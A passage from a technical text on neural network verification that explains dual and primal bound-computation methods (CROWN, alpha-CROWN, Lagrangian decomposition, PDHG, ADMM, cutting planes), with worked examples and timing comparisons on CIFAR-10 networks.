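The fastest dual methods evaluate the dual at a single point, without taking any ascent steps. Two examples, both published in 2018, are Wong and Kolter's method (LP-GREEDY in the previous section) and Zhang and colleagues' CROWN. Both bound each unstable neuron below by the line y = αv and above by the upper side of its triangle, which has slope s = u/(u − l). They carry the output's coefficients backwards through the network. Let cₖ be the coefficients of the post-activations yₖ, and hₖ those of the pre-activations vₖ.

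1. Start at the last layer with cₙ₋₁ = Wₙᵀ.
2. To pass back through a ReLU layer, multiply each entry of cₖ by a slope to get hₖ. For an unstable neuron, the slope is α if the entry is positive and s if it is negative. For a stable neuron, it is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off.
3. To pass back through an affine layer, compute cₖ₋₁ = Wₖᵀhₖ. Repeat steps 2 and 3 down to h₁.
4. Collect the constants and minimise what remains, a linear function of the input, over C.

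The result is the lower bound

L = bₙ + Σₖ hₖᵀbₖ + Σ s·l·|c| + min over x ∈ C of h₁ᵀW₁x,

where the second sum runs over the unstable neurons whose coefficient c is negative. These neurons use the upper line, which does not pass through the origin and so contributes a constant.

De Palma and colleagues, following Salman and colleagues, describe this recursion as an assignment of dual variables. With their signs reversed, hₖ and cₖ are multipliers on the affine equations and on the lines that bound the ReLUs. This form of the dual has no separate bounds on the post-activations, so any variable with a nonzero coefficient could make the minimum minus infinity. Step 3 makes these coefficients zero.

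In the small example, p = 0.25 + x₂ − y, and a multiplier λ on the upper side of the triangle changes the coefficient of y to λ − 1. Bound propagation makes this coefficient zero by setting λ = 1, so its bound of −0.25 is the dual's value at that point.

The lower line does not affect the bound in that example, because y has a negative coefficient. In larger networks many coefficients are positive, and the bound then depends on α. Wong and Kolter set α = s, which makes the two lines parallel. CROWN sets α = 1 if u ≥ −l and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lines.

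Neither rule is always better, as the two-neuron example from the first section shows. Write t = x₁ − x₂, which lies between −2 and 2, so that y₁ = max(0, t − 1) and y₂ = max(0, t + 1). The task is to find an upper limit on y₂ − 2y₁. The upper line for y₂ and the lower line for y₁ give

y₂ − 2y₁ ≤ ¾(t + 2) − 2α(t − 1).

The right-hand side is largest at an endpoint of t's range, so the bound is the larger of 3 − 2α and 6α. The pre-activation of y₁ ranges from −3 to 1, so CROWN sets α = 0 and gets 3, no better than interval arithmetic. Wong and Kolter's rule sets α = 1/4 and gets 2.5. The best choice is α = 3/8, which gives 2.25, the same as the linear program. On the trained network that De Palma and colleagues tested, however, CROWN's bounds were much tighter on average than Wong and Kolter's, for a similar amount of computation.

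### Supergradient ascent

A solver that is not satisfied with its first dual point can move to a better one. The dual function d(λ) of the small example, with y kept between 0 and 1, has two straight pieces:

- −0.75 + λ/2 for λ from 0 to 1
- 0.25 − λ/2 for λ from 1 to 2.

The sign of the dual function's slope determines whether the solver should raise or lower λ. The slope equals the amount by which the inner minimisation's solution violates the dualised constraint. For λ below 1, that solution is x = (1, 0) with y = 1. The triangle relaxation limits y to 1/2 there, so the slope is 1/2 and λ should increase. For λ between 1 and 2, the solution has y = 0, which is 1/2 below the limit, so the slope is −1/2 and λ should decrease.

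The function has a kink at λ = 1, so it has no gradient there. Any number from −1/2 to 1/2 is a supergradient at that point, meaning the slope of a line that touches the function there and never falls below it. Supergradient ascent repeatedly computes a supergradient at the current multipliers and moves them in its direction.

Starting from λ = 0 with step size 0.8, the multiplier moves to 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, giving bounds of −0.55, −0.35 and −0.35. With a fixed step size, λ then alternates between 0.8 and 1.2 forever. Halving the step size at 1.2 takes λ to 1 and the bound to −0.25. Practical solvers shrink their steps over time for this reason. Each bound is valid whenever the solver stops, but none can exceed −0.25, the optimal value of the triangle relaxation, so no number of steps will prove this property.

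Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, applied this idea to whole networks. They attach multipliers μₖ to the affine equations vₖ = Wₖyₖ₋₁ + bₖ (where y₀ is the input x) and λₖ to the ReLU equations yₖ = max(0, vₖ). The only constraints left are the input set C and the range of each neuron. The Lagrangian then splits into separate terms for each layer's variables. With signs adapted to a lower bound, and with μₙ = −1, one iteration has four steps:

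1. Minimise −μ₁ᵀW₁x over the input set.
2. For each post-activation, compute its coefficient in λₖ − Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁. Set the post-activation to the bottom of its range if the coefficient is positive and to the top if it is negative.
3. For each pre-activation of an unstable neuron, minimise μv − λ·max(0, v) by comparing v = l, v = 0 and v = u. For a stable neuron, compare only l and u.
4. Add the minima and the constant terms to get the current bound. Then move each multiplier in the direction of its equation's violation, which is vₖ − Wₖyₖ₋₁ − bₖ for μₖ and yₖ − max(0, vₖ) for λₖ.

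Each iteration multiplies once by each weight matrix and once by its transpose, and the solver stores two multipliers per hidden neuron for each bound it computes. Setting all the multipliers in the sums to zero gives the interval bound. For ReLU networks, the best multipliers give the minimum of the triangle relaxation.

The dual function is concave, so ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum. Dvijotham and colleagues contrast this with Wong and Kolter's formulation, which is convenient for training but makes the search for the best multipliers nonconvex. Their method also extends to other activation functions and input sets. Only step 3 depends on the activation function, and it has a closed-form solution for sigmoid and tanh as well. Only step 1 depends on the input set, which could, for example, contain all images that differ from the original in at most k pixels.

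Because the method reproduces a known linear program on ReLU networks, Dvijotham and colleagues focused their comparisons on image classifiers with smooth activations. They allowed 300 seconds for each pair of image and rival class. For changes of up to about two grey levels per pixel, their upper bounds on the error rate nearly matched the lower bounds from an attack. The gap was wider for larger changes.

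### Lagrangian Decomposition

The method above chooses v and y separately for each neuron, so the two values can be inconsistent. In the small example with μ = 1/2 and λ = 0, step 3 selects v = −1 and step 2 selects y = 1, although a neuron with input −1 outputs 0. The resulting bound is −1.25, which is worse than the interval bound of −0.75.

Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, avoid such contradictions by splitting the problem at different places. Each block contains one layer of ReLUs, relaxed to triangles, and the affine layer after it. The first block contains only the input set and the first affine layer. Neighbouring blocks then share only the pre-activations vₖ. The method gives each block its own copy, vₖᴬ for the block that produces the values and vₖᴮ for the block that receives them. The copies ought to be equal,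 and a multiplier ρₖ puts a price on their disagreement:

q(ρ) = min of vₙᴬ + Σₖ ρₖᵀ(vₖᴮ − vₖᴬ),

where the minimum is over all the blocks independently. By weak duality, q(ρ) is a valid lower bound for every ρ, positive or negative.

Each block has a closed-form solution. The first block minimises −ρ₁ᵀW₁x over the input set. In every later block, each neuron minimises

ρv − ωy,

where ρ is the neuron's entry of ρₖ and ω its entry of Wₖ₊₁ᵀρₖ₊₁, with ρₙ = −1. For an unstable neuron the minimum lies at a corner of the triangle, so the solver evaluates the expression at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) and keeps the smallest value. Computing Wₖ₊₁ᵀρₖ₊₁ is like a backward pass through the layer, and computing the next copy, vₖ₊₁ᴬ = Wₖ₊₁yₖ + bₖ₊₁, is a forward pass. The supergradient is the disagreement vₖᴮ − vₖᴬ. The solver needs one multiplier per hidden neuron, half as many as Dvijotham and colleagues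 use.

In the small example, the first block contains both x₁ and x₂, and the bound is q(ρ) = 0.25 − max(ρ, 1 − ρ) for ρ between 0 and 1. The bound is −0.75 at ρ = 0, rises to −0.25 at ρ = 1/2 and falls back to −0.75 at ρ = 1.

Both duals have the same maximum, but a solver that stops early never reaches it, so their values at other points matter too. Bunel and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, q(μ) is at least as high as the earlier dual's value at (μ, λ), for every μ and λ. The proof compares the two duals one neuron at a time:

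1. Set ρ = μ. The neuron's term in q is then the minimum of μv − ωy over the triangle. For an unstable neuron, this minimum lies at a corner.
2. At every corner y = max(0, v), so adding λ(y − max(0, v)) changes nothing.
3. Split the sum into a part that depends on v, μv − λ·max(0, v), and a part that depends on y, (λ − ω)y. Minimising the parts separately can only lower the total, because v and y no longer have to match.
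4. The two separate minima are the terms that the earlier dual computes in its steps 3 and 2.

At μ = 1/2 and λ = 0 in the small example, the earlier dual gives −1.25, while the decomposition gives −0.25 with the same μ. De Palma and colleagues also showed that the two agree if λₖ = Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁ in every layer, which makes the coefficient of every post-activation zero. In the example, this means λ = 1. The decomposition therefore searches only part of the earlier dual's space, and that part always contains an optimum.

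De Palma and colleagues also proved that one backward pass can turn any propagation bound for a ReLU network into a starting point for either dual, with the same value as the bound. An iterative solver can therefore start from CROWN's bound, and if it keeps the best value it finds, its final bound is never worse than CROWN's.

### The proximal solver

Supergradient ascent needs a schedule of step sizes, and a badly chosen step can lower the bound. Bunel and colleagues therefore designed a second solver for the same decomposition. It adds a quadratic penalty on the disagreement between copies,

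Σₖ ‖vₖᴮ − vₖᴬ‖² / (2ηₖ),

and alternates between reducing the penalised objective over the network's variables and updating the prices by ρₖ ← ρₖ + (vₖᴮ − vₖᴬ)/ηₖ. This scheme is the augmented Lagrangian method, which is equivalent to proximal maximisation of the dual. A large η makes the inner problem easier but allows only small changes in the prices.

The penalty couples the blocks, so the inner problem no longer has a closed-form solution. The solver reduces it approximately with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which handles one block at a time as follows:

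1. Replace the penalised objective by its linear approximation at the current point.
2. Minimise this linear function over the block. This is the same corner comparison as before, with updated prices.
3. Move part of the way from the current point towards the minimiser. The new point is an average of two feasible points, so it is feasible too. The objective along this line is a quadratic in one variable, so a formula gives the best step length.

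In the experiments, the solver made only two such passes over the network before each update of the dual variables. It returns the value of q at the final dual variables, because the approximate minimum of the penalised problem is not itself a safe bound. Each iteration takes longer than a supergradient step. Users have to choose η instead of a step size.

### Times and bounds against Gurobi

De Palma and colleagues measured the trade-off between speed and tightness on CIFAR-10 images, using an adversarially trained convolutional network with 6,244 ReLUs. For each image, they bounded the margin against each of the nine other classes, allowing every pixel to change by up to 12/255. Gurobi solved the triangle relaxation exactly on four cores of an i9-7900X CPU and reused each solution as the starting point for the next class. The other methods ran on one Nvidia Titan V GPU. All of them used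 the same intermediate bounds, and the dual solvers' iteration counts were chosen to give equal average times.

Gurobi was by far the slowest method. Stopping it soon after the time needed for 400 proximal iterations made its bounds much worse and saved little time, because each iteration of its simplex method is slow. The dual solvers took about a thousand times as long as CROWN but gave clearly tighter bounds, which improved with more iterations. In equal time, supergradient ascent on the decomposition consistently gave better bounds than the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues, and the proximal solver gave better bounds still on average.

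A second experiment ran the same methods inside a branch-and-bound verifier, with 100 properties for each of three networks: Base (3,172 ReLUs), Wide (6,244) and Deep (6,756). Gurobi solved several subproblems in parallel on six cores of an i7-6850K CPU, while the GPU methods solved batches of 200 or 300 on one Nvidia Titan Xp. The table gives the average time per property and the share of properties undecided after one hour. Each undecided property counts as a full hour in the average.

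| Method for the output bound | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 1,352 s, 25% | 1,237 s, 17% | 783 s, 7% |
| Better of CROWN and Wong–Kolter | 2,418 s, 66% | 3,043 s, 84% | 2,055 s, 53% |
| Dvijotham and colleagues' dual | 813 s, 20% | 639 s, 13% | 257 s, 4% |
| Decomposition, supergradient | 776 s, 19% | 562 s, 12% | 229 s, 3% |
| Decomposition, proximal | 809 s, 20% | 499 s, 10% | 207 s, 3% |

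Gurobi's bounds were the tightest, but on the Base network it handled only about 5 subproblems per second, compared with about 206 for the proximal solver. Propagation alone was even faster, but its bounds were too loose to close enough branches. Unlike one-pass propagation, the iterative solvers could also start each subproblem from its parent's multipliers. The three iterative solvers differed little, especially on the Base network, so most of the gain over Gurobi comes from using any fast dual solver.

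That gain depends on the hardware. In the 2020 experiments, where Gurobi had one CPU core and solved subproblems one after another, the proximal solver was 4.3, 3.3 and 7.8 times as fast on the three networks. In the table, where Gurobi had more cores, the ratios are 1.7, 2.5 and 3.8. The two experiments used different selections of properties, so the extra cores may not explain the whole change. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a GPU with a CPU may look unfair, but they consider being able to use a GPU a large part of the methods' advantage.

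### α-CROWN: tuning the slopes

CROWN fixes each lower slope α by a rule, although any value between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, proposed optimising these slopes, a method now known as α-CROWN. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the backward recursion with the current slopes and compute the bound.
2. Use automatic differentiation, the standard tool for training networks, to find how the bound changes with each slope.
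3. Move the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, and reset any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end.

With fixed intermediate bounds, the slopes act as dual variables of the triangle relaxation, and the best slopes give its exact minimum. In the two-neuron example, α = 3/8 gave the linear program's limit of 2.25. In a deep network, the bound is not a concave function of the slopes, so the search may stop short of the best values, but the bound is still valid wherever it stops.

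α-CROWN can nevertheless give a tighter bound than an exact LP solver, because its intermediate bounds also come from the backward recursion and so depend on the slopes in earlier layers. Raising the output bound by gradient ascent can also tighten the intermediate bounds, which shrinks the triangles. In a linear program, l and u must be constants, because the upper side y ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l) is nonlinear if they vary.

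Adding a third ReLU to the two-neuron example shows the effect. Its input is v = y₂ − 2y₁, and the output of the network is p = 2.3 − max(0, v). The true maximum of v is 2, so the true minimum of p is 0.3 and the property holds.

- **LP with fixed intermediate bounds.** CROWN gives v the range from −1 to 3, so the upper side of the third triangle is ¾(v + 1). The linear program finds that v is at most 2.25, where this side has height 2.4375. The lower bound on p is about −0.14, and the proof fails.
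- **α-CROWN.** With slopes of 3/8 for y₁ and 1/2 for y₂, the range of v shrinks to −0.5 to 2.25. The new upper side has height 2.25 at v = 2.25, so p is at least 0.05, and the proof succeeds.

This does not break the convex relaxation barrier. LP-ALL, which also solves linear programs for the hidden neurons, reaches 0.05 here too. α-CROWN can never beat LP-ALL, because each of its intermediate bounds is at best the optimum of the corresponding linear program. But it can beat the usual combination of quick intermediate bounds and one exact solve at the output.

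Xu and colleagues plotted the LP and α-CROWN bounds for a trained network. At first, an LP with CROWN-style intermediate bounds gave a much tighter bound than α-CROWN, but α-CROWN's bound soon became the tighter one. When they rebuilt the LP with the tuned intermediate bounds, its bound was only slightly tighter than α-CROWN's.

They then used α-CROWN in branch and bound, taking 100 gradient steps for the initial problem and at most 10 for each batch of subproblems. They ran it on one core of an i7-7700K CPU and one GTX 1080 Ti GPU. On the Deep network, a verifier that solved each subproblem with Gurobi took 2,855 seconds per property on average. Using large GPU batches with untuned slopes was no faster, at 2,999 seconds. Tuning the slopes reduced the time to 287 seconds with one subproblem at a time and to 82 seconds with batches. Tuning was therefore essential, and the GPU's parallelism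 helped only once the bounds were tight enough. On a single CPU core without a GPU, the method was still much faster than the Gurobi-based verifier.

Xu and colleagues also compared α-CROWN with a verifier based on Lagrangian decomposition, again with one CPU core and one GPU. The Lagrangian verifier took 230 seconds on the Deep network, where α-CROWN took 82, and 511 seconds on the Wide network, where α-CROWN took 375. On the hardest properties of the Base network, the two were almost equal, at 628 and 634 seconds. These times are for whole verifiers, so they don't measure the quality of the bounds alone.

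α-CROWN also has a weakness in branch and bound, because it makes a split neuron linear but does not otherwise enforce the split. Xu and colleagues give a small example in which two neurons both compute max(0, x) for x between −1 and 1, and the output is their difference, which is always 0. One branch fixes the first neuron as off and the second as on. Apart from x = 0, no input satisfies both conditions, but the recursion ignores them, minimises −x over the whole range and returns −1. Splitting further cannot help, since both neurons are already fixed. Their verifier therefore calls an LP solver when it gets stuck, to detect branches that contain no valid input. β-CROWN, a later extension, adds multipliers for the split constraints themselves.

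### Bound propagation in 2025 and 2026

Verification research in 2025 and 2026 has kept building on the α-CROWN recursion. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that bound propagation scales to networks with millions of neurons. They cite methods that combine it with branch and bound, cutting planes and, in 2025, domain clipping. They note that these combinations usually become less effective as the allowed input change grows, because more neurons become unstable and the relaxations loosen.

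Chiu and colleagues show that for a single layer whose pre-activations range over a box, the best slopes give the exact minimum of any weighted sum of that layer's ReLU outputs. The looseness comes from the box, and it can be especially large when the input set is a Euclidean ball around the original input. The smallest box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

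SDP-CROWN (2025) addresses this by requiring each linear bound to hold only where the box overlaps an ellipsoid. It keeps the slopes α and the backward recursion, and adds a parameter for the ellipsoid, which it optimises together with the slopes. The 2026 method also keeps the recursion, but describes the set of possible pre-activations more precisely and optimises the slopes of the upper lines as well.

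## First-order methods that work on the primal problem

A primal solver searches over the inputs and neuron values of the relaxation instead of over multipliers. First-order versions use gradients and matrix–vector products, so they are as well suited to GPUs as dual methods are. However, the triangle constraints tie each layer's values to those of the previous layer, so a plain gradient step usually leaves the feasible set. A primal solver also needs a way to obtain lower bounds, because the value at a feasible point is only an upper bound on the relaxation's minimum.

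### Primal-dual hybrid gradient and a chain of constraints

The best-known general method of this kind is primal-dual hybrid gradient (PDHG), which updates a primal point w and multipliers λ together. To minimise cᵀw subject to Aw ≥ b, with finite limits on each entry of w, it repeats two steps:

1. Move w against the direction c − Aᵀλ and clip each entry to its limits.
2. Move λ in the direction b − A(2w′ − w), where w′ is the new point and w the old one, and reset negative entries to zero.

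Each iteration needs one multiplication by A and one by Aᵀ, with no factorisation. But w generally satisfies Aw ≥ b only in the limit.

Bunel, Hinder and colleagues (2020), in *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems*, give a simple program on which PDHG and similar methods are slow. It has n variables in a chain:

minimise −xₙ subject to 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ xᵢ ≤ xᵢ₋₁ for i = 2, …, n.

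The solution sets every variable to 1. Suppose the solver starts with all variables and multipliers at zero. The objective involves only xₙ, so at first only xₙ changes. Each constraint links two neighbouring variables, so the change spreads by at most one variable per iteration, and x₁ stays at zero for at least n − 1 iterations.

A network has the same chain structure, with layers in place of single variables. But even a deep classifier is a short chain, so this argument does not explain how badly PDHG did in practice. Bunel and colleagues report in a footnote that their own implementation had not converged after 100,000 iterations on the verification problems they tried.

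PDLP, a later general-purpose solver, is built on PDHG. According to *Parameter Tuning with Generalization Guarantees for GPU-Accelerated Linear Programming* (2026), it adds preconditioning (rescaling the problem), adaptive restarts, adaptive step sizes, and updates to the balance between primal and dual steps. Lu and Yang note that first-order methods were traditionally seen as too inaccurate for general-purpose use.

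### Writing each neuron as a mixture

Bunel and colleagues remove the difficult constraints by changing variables. For a given pre-activation v, the triangle lets an unstable neuron's output y lie anywhere between a lower limit, low = max(0, v), and an upper limit, up = u(v − l)/(u − l). Any such value is a mixture of the two limits:

y = (1 − θ)·low + θ·up, with θ between 0 and 1.

Once the solver has chosen the input x and one θ per unstable neuron, a forward pass determines everything else. The only remaining constraints are x ∈ C and 0 ≤ θ ≤ 1. If C is a box, the solver can restore feasibility after any step by clipping. This allows projected gradient descent:

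1. Run the forward pass to get every v and y and the output p.
2. Backpropagate to get the gradient of p with respect to x and every θ. For a neuron whose output has gradient g, the gradient with respect to θ is g·(up − low).
3. Step against the gradient and clip x and θ to their ranges.

In the small example, where p = 0.25 + x₂ − y and v = x₁ + x₂ − 1, suppose gradient descent starts at x = (0.5, 0.5) and θ = 0.5. Then v = 0, low = 0, up = 0.5, y = 0.25 and p = 0.5. Software usually takes the ReLU's slope at v = 0 to be 0, which gives a gradient of −0.25 for x₁, 0.75 for x₂ and −0.5 for θ. A step of size 2, followed by clipping, gives x = (1, 0) and θ = 1. At this point p = −0.25, which is the minimum of the triangle relaxation.

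Bunel and colleagues point out that if θ stays at 0, every neuron behaves as a real ReLU and the procedure becomes an ordinary gradient attack on the network. Letting θ vary strengthens the attack, because the attacker can also place each neuron anywhere in its triangle.

The new problem is not convex, because θ multiplies quantities that depend on x and on the θ values of earlier layers. In the small example, p contains the product θx₁. The new problem still has the same minimum as the relaxation, because every feasible point of the relaxation has a matching θ, which is (y − low)/(up − low), or any value if low equals up. Every choice of x and θ also gives a feasible point, as long as low never exceeds up.

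That last condition holds if the intermediate bounds contain every pre-activation that the relaxed earlier layers can produce. Bounds computed with interval arithmetic always do. Branch and bound can violate the condition, because fixing a neuron as off requires v ≤ 0, but a forward pass from an arbitrary x and θ may still give a positive v. The method is therefore better suited to a single bounding problem than to a search tree.

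On the chain, the mixture is xᵢ = −(1 − θᵢ) + θᵢxᵢ₋₁. The all-zero starting point corresponds to θᵢ = 1 for every i. The gradient with respect to x₁ is then −1, so one step of length 1 raises x₁ to 1. The forward pass carries this change to all the other variables, so one iteration solves the program for any n.

### A lower bound at every step

Backpropagation also supplies the multipliers for a valid lower bound. Let g be the gradient of p with respect to a neuron's output y. If g is positive, the constraint that matters is y ≥ low, and if g is negative, it is y ≤ up. Add to the objective, for every neuron, the term

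g·(low − y) if g > 0, or g·(up − y) if g < 0.

The result is a Lagrangian, so its minimum is a lower bound on the relaxation's minimum. The Lagrangian is convex, so it never falls below its tangent plane at the current point. The solver minimises this plane over the input set and the neurons' ranges, which for boxes takes only a sign check per variable. Subtracting the plane's minimum from the current p gives the duality gap, the largest amount by which p can exceed the relaxation's minimum.

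In the small example, g = −1, so the Lagrangian is 0.25 + (x₂ − x₁)/2 and its minimum is −0.25. The gap is 0.75 at the starting point and zero after one step.

In deeper networks, the multipliers improve as θ converges. Descent moves each θ towards 0 where g is positive and towards 1 where g is negative. Once every θ has reached its corresponding value, the gradient passes back through the same limits that appear in the Lagrangian, so the coefficients of the hidden neurons cancel. The calculation is then bound propagation, with each lower slope α equal to the ReLU's slope at the current point, which is 0 if the neuron is off and 1 if it is on.

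This causes a problem that the convergence theory doesn't cover, because it assumes smooth limits and max(0, v) has a kink. In the previous section's two-neuron example, the task is to find an upper limit on y₂ − 2y₁. In minimisation form, the relaxation's optimum is −2.25 and lies at the kink of y₁. The matching lower bound needs a slope of 3/8 there, but automatic differentiation normally returns 0 or 1, which give bounds of −3 and −6. The solver can therefore find the optimal primal point and still fail to certify it. Bunel and colleagues suggest smoothing the functions or using a nonsmooth method, and leave both to future work. Softplus, a smooth activation that resembles the ReLU, satisfies the assumption.

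### Degenerate points and how to leave them

Gradient descent can also stop at a point that is not the minimum. For a triangle, a neuron's two limits are equal at the corners (l, 0) and (u, u). When the limits are equal, changing θ does not change y, so the gradient with respect to θ is zero. But θ still affects the gradients of earlier variables, and a bad value can keep gradient descent from finding any direction of improvement, even though one exists.

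The small example has such a point at x = (0, 0) with θ = 0. At this point, v = −1, both limits are 0, and p = 0.25. The gradient is zero for θ and x₁ and positive for x₂, which is already at its lowest value, so descent stops 0.5 above the minimum. Setting θ = 1 leaves y and p unchanged but changes the gradient for x₁ to −1/2, so the solver can then move to (1, 0).

That point is stationary but not a local minimum, since changing x₁ and θ together would lower p. With curved limits, a degenerate point can be a local minimum. Bunel and colleagues give the example of minimising z between s² − 1 and 1 − s², for s from −1 to 1. The mixture of the two limits is (1 − 2θ)(s² − 1). At s = 1 its value is 0 for every θ, and if θ is above 1/2, every nearby value is at least 0. The global minimum is −1, at s = 0 and θ = 0.

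Their escape procedure goes through the neurons from last to first. If a neuron's limits coincide, the procedure sets its θ to 0 when g is positive and to 1 when g is negative. The order matters because g depends on the θ values of all later neurons, so those must be set first. No neuron's output changes, and the pass takes about as long as one backpropagation.

The chain needs this procedure if it starts from θ = 0, the starting point the paper gives for its one-step claim. At θ = 0, x₂ to xₙ all equal −1, and for n ≥ 3 every gradient is zero. The escape pass sets θ₃ to θₙ to 1, and two gradient steps then reach the solution. The one-step claim does hold from θ = 1, which represents the all-zero point.

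A solver may also approach a degenerate point without reaching it. Near such a point, up − low is small but not zero, so changing θ shifts the later neurons slightly. The full algorithm estimates this shift and changes θ only when the expected gain is large enough relative to it. It then checks that the objective fell as predicted and that its gradient estimates are still accurate, and becomes more conservative if either check fails.

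For smooth limits, Bunel and colleagues prove that this algorithm reaches a gap of ε after a number of gradient computations proportional to 1/ε³. If the iterates stay away from degenerate points, plain descent needs a number of them proportional to 1/ε. The constants can be very large. In one of their examples, where each stage doubles the previous value, the constant that limits the safe step size grows as 4ⁿ.

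### Times and bounds on CIFAR-10

Bunel and colleagues tested descent without the escape procedure on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with ReLU or softplus activations. They added momentum and a line search, started every θ at 0.5, and stopped after 50 iterations or when the relative gap fell below 1%. For comparison, they ran the dual solver of Dvijotham and colleagues for up to 500 iterations, stopping early if it matched the bound from descent. All methods used intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic.

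The bounds below are averages over the test set. They are upper limits on the attacker's objective, so smaller numbers are tighter.

| Network | Hidden units | Interval bound | Dual solver | θ-reformulation | Dual time | θ time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, ReLU | 100 | 17.0 | 13.7 | 5.68 | 349 ms | 91 ms |
| Small, ReLU | 8,308 | 743 | 544 | 435 | 711 ms | 177 ms |
| Medium, ReLU | 46,912 | 2.4 million | 1.6 million | 1.5 million | 1,100 ms | 175 ms |
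| Tiny, softplus | 100 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 5.97 | 414 ms | 7.8 ms |
| Small, softplus | 8,308 | 6,500 | 5,100 | 3,930 | 855 ms | 65 ms |
| Medium, softplus | 46,912 | 2.0 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.3 billion | 1,700 ms | 214 ms |

On the tiny ReLU network, the general-purpose solvers ECOS and SCS found an optimum of 5.64 in 43 and 170 seconds, respectively. The new method came within 0.04 of that value in under a tenth of a second. Neither general-purpose solver was practical on the larger networks.

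The new method reached the 1% gap on 73%, 97% and 100% of problems for the tiny, small and medium ReLU networks, after an average of 18, 9 and 5 iterations. For the softplus networks, it reached the gap on 100%, 100% and 59% of problems. Bunel and colleagues suggest that the dual solver is slower because its objective is very nonsmooth. They also note that a good starting point for its multipliers is hard to guess because they have no natural range, whereas θ always lies between 0 and 1.

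These figures measure how fast the solvers converge, but give little evidence of what they can prove. Nothing is certified when the attacker's objective may reach 435 or 1.5 million, and 1% of 1.5 million is still 15,000. The values are probably this large because the interval bounds are loose. The comparison also left out Gurobi and Lagrangian Decomposition, so it does not show that primal methods beat the best dual ones.

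Speeds were similar on a second set of networks, trained with interval bounds to withstand changes of 8/255. The θ-reformulation took 93 to 297 milliseconds on the ReLU versions, compared with 338 to 1,171 for the dual solver. Solving the relaxation barely tightened the bounds on these networks, because this training makes the interval bounds nearly as tight as the optimum. Neurons came close to degenerate points, unlike on the adversarially trained networks, so Bunel and colleagues warn that these networks may need the full escape algorithm.

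### Operator splitting with ADMM

Another way to handle the links between layers is to relax them and restore them gradually. In *DeepSplit* (2021), Chen, Wong and colleagues do this with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). They aimed to solve the relaxation to high accuracy on networks of sizes where verifiers usually use weaker relaxations. Henriksen and Lomuscio's 2021 method, also called DeepSplit, is unrelated and chooses which neuron to split in branch and bound.

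Count affine and ReLU layers separately, from 1 to N. Let a₀ be the input, aₖ the values after layer k, and a_N the output p. Each layer also has private copies of its input, rₖ, and of its output, sₖ. The pair (rₖ, sₖ) must satisfy the layer's own constraint, which is an affine equation or a set of triangles. The copies must also agree with the shared values, so rₖ = aₖ₋₁ and sₖ = aₖ. ADMM puts a quadratic penalty of weight β on any disagreement and keeps running totals of it, λₖ for the inputs and νₖ for the outputs. One iteration has three steps:

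1. **Shared values.** Set each hidden aₖ to the average of rₖ₊₁ − λₖ₊₁ and sₖ − νₖ. Set a₀ to the point of C nearest to r₁ − λ₁, and the output a_N to s_N − ν_N − 1/β.
2. **Private copies.** For each layer, find the pair (rₖ, sₖ) that satisfies the layer's constraint and lies nearest to (aₖ₋₁ + λₖ, aₖ + νₖ).
3. **Running totals.** Add aₖ₋₁ − rₖ to λₖ and aₖ − sₖ to νₖ.

Step 2 has a closed form for both kinds of layer. In a ReLU layer, each neuron's pair moves to the nearest point of its triangle. With l = −1 and u = 1, for example, the pair (0, 1) lies above the triangle and moves to (0.2, 0.6) on the upper side. An affine layer with weights W and bias b leads to a least-squares problem, whose solution is

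rₖ = (I + WᵀW)⁻¹(aₖ₋₁ + λₖ + Wᵀ(aₖ + νₖ − b)), with sₖ = Wrₖ + b.

Unlike an interior-point method, the solver can factorise the matrix I + WᵀW once and reuse the factors in every iteration and for every image, because the matrix never changes. It can also update all layers at the same time, whereas a forward pass has to go through them in order. However, a direct implementation needs more memory than Lagrangian Decomposition, because it stores five numbers for every pre-activation and five for every post-activation, rather than one multiplier per hidden neuron.

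ADMM's additional copies let it compute every update exactly, whereas the proximal solver for Lagrangian Decomposition solves its penalised problem only approximately. For a convex problem that has a solution and optimal multipliers, ADMM converges for any positive β, although a poor choice can slow it down. After N iterations, its error is of order 1/N, compared with 1/√N for subgradient methods. Ignoring constants, ADMM needs about 100 iterations to reach an error of 0.01, while subgradient methods need about 10,000.

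Before convergence, the output value a_N is not a bound, because the copies still have different values. If every variable starts at zero, the first iteration sets a_N to −1/β for any network.

The multipliers do give a valid bound. Drop the quadratic penalty and keep the prices βλₖ and βνₖ on the disagreements. By weak duality, the minimum of

a_N + β Σₖ [λₖᵀ(aₖ₋₁ − rₖ) + νₖᵀ(aₖ − sₖ)]

is a lower bound for any λₖ and νₖ, converged or not. The sum separates into small problems. The shared values and the inputs of affine layers each go to one end of their range, and each ReLU pair goes to a corner of its triangle. The ranges must be finite, because the coefficients of the shared values vanish only at convergence, so the solver has to use the intermediate bounds here. Evaluating this bound takes about as much work as one pass through the network and its transpose, so a verifier can do it every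 few iterations.

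## Cutting planes for the convex hull of a single neuron

With fixed intermediate bounds, none of the solvers described so far can give a lower bound above the minimum of the triangle relaxation. In the running example, where y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and p = 0.25 + x₂ − y, that minimum is −0.25, so they all fail to prove a true property. Anderson and colleagues get past this limit, while still relaxing one neuron at a time, by taking the convex hull of a ReLU together with the affine function that feeds it. The relaxation then depends on the neuron's individual inputs and not only on their weighted sum. This hull can have exponentially many sides, but a solver can start from the triangle relaxation and add only the sides it needs, because a simple test finds the most violated one at any given point.

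### The hull in the running example

The neuron in the running example has two inputs, so its possible values (x₁, x₂, y) form a surface in three dimensions. The surface is flat at y = 0 where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and then rises to the point (1, 1, 1). Its convex hull is a tetrahedron with corners (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the four sides are:

- y ≥ 0
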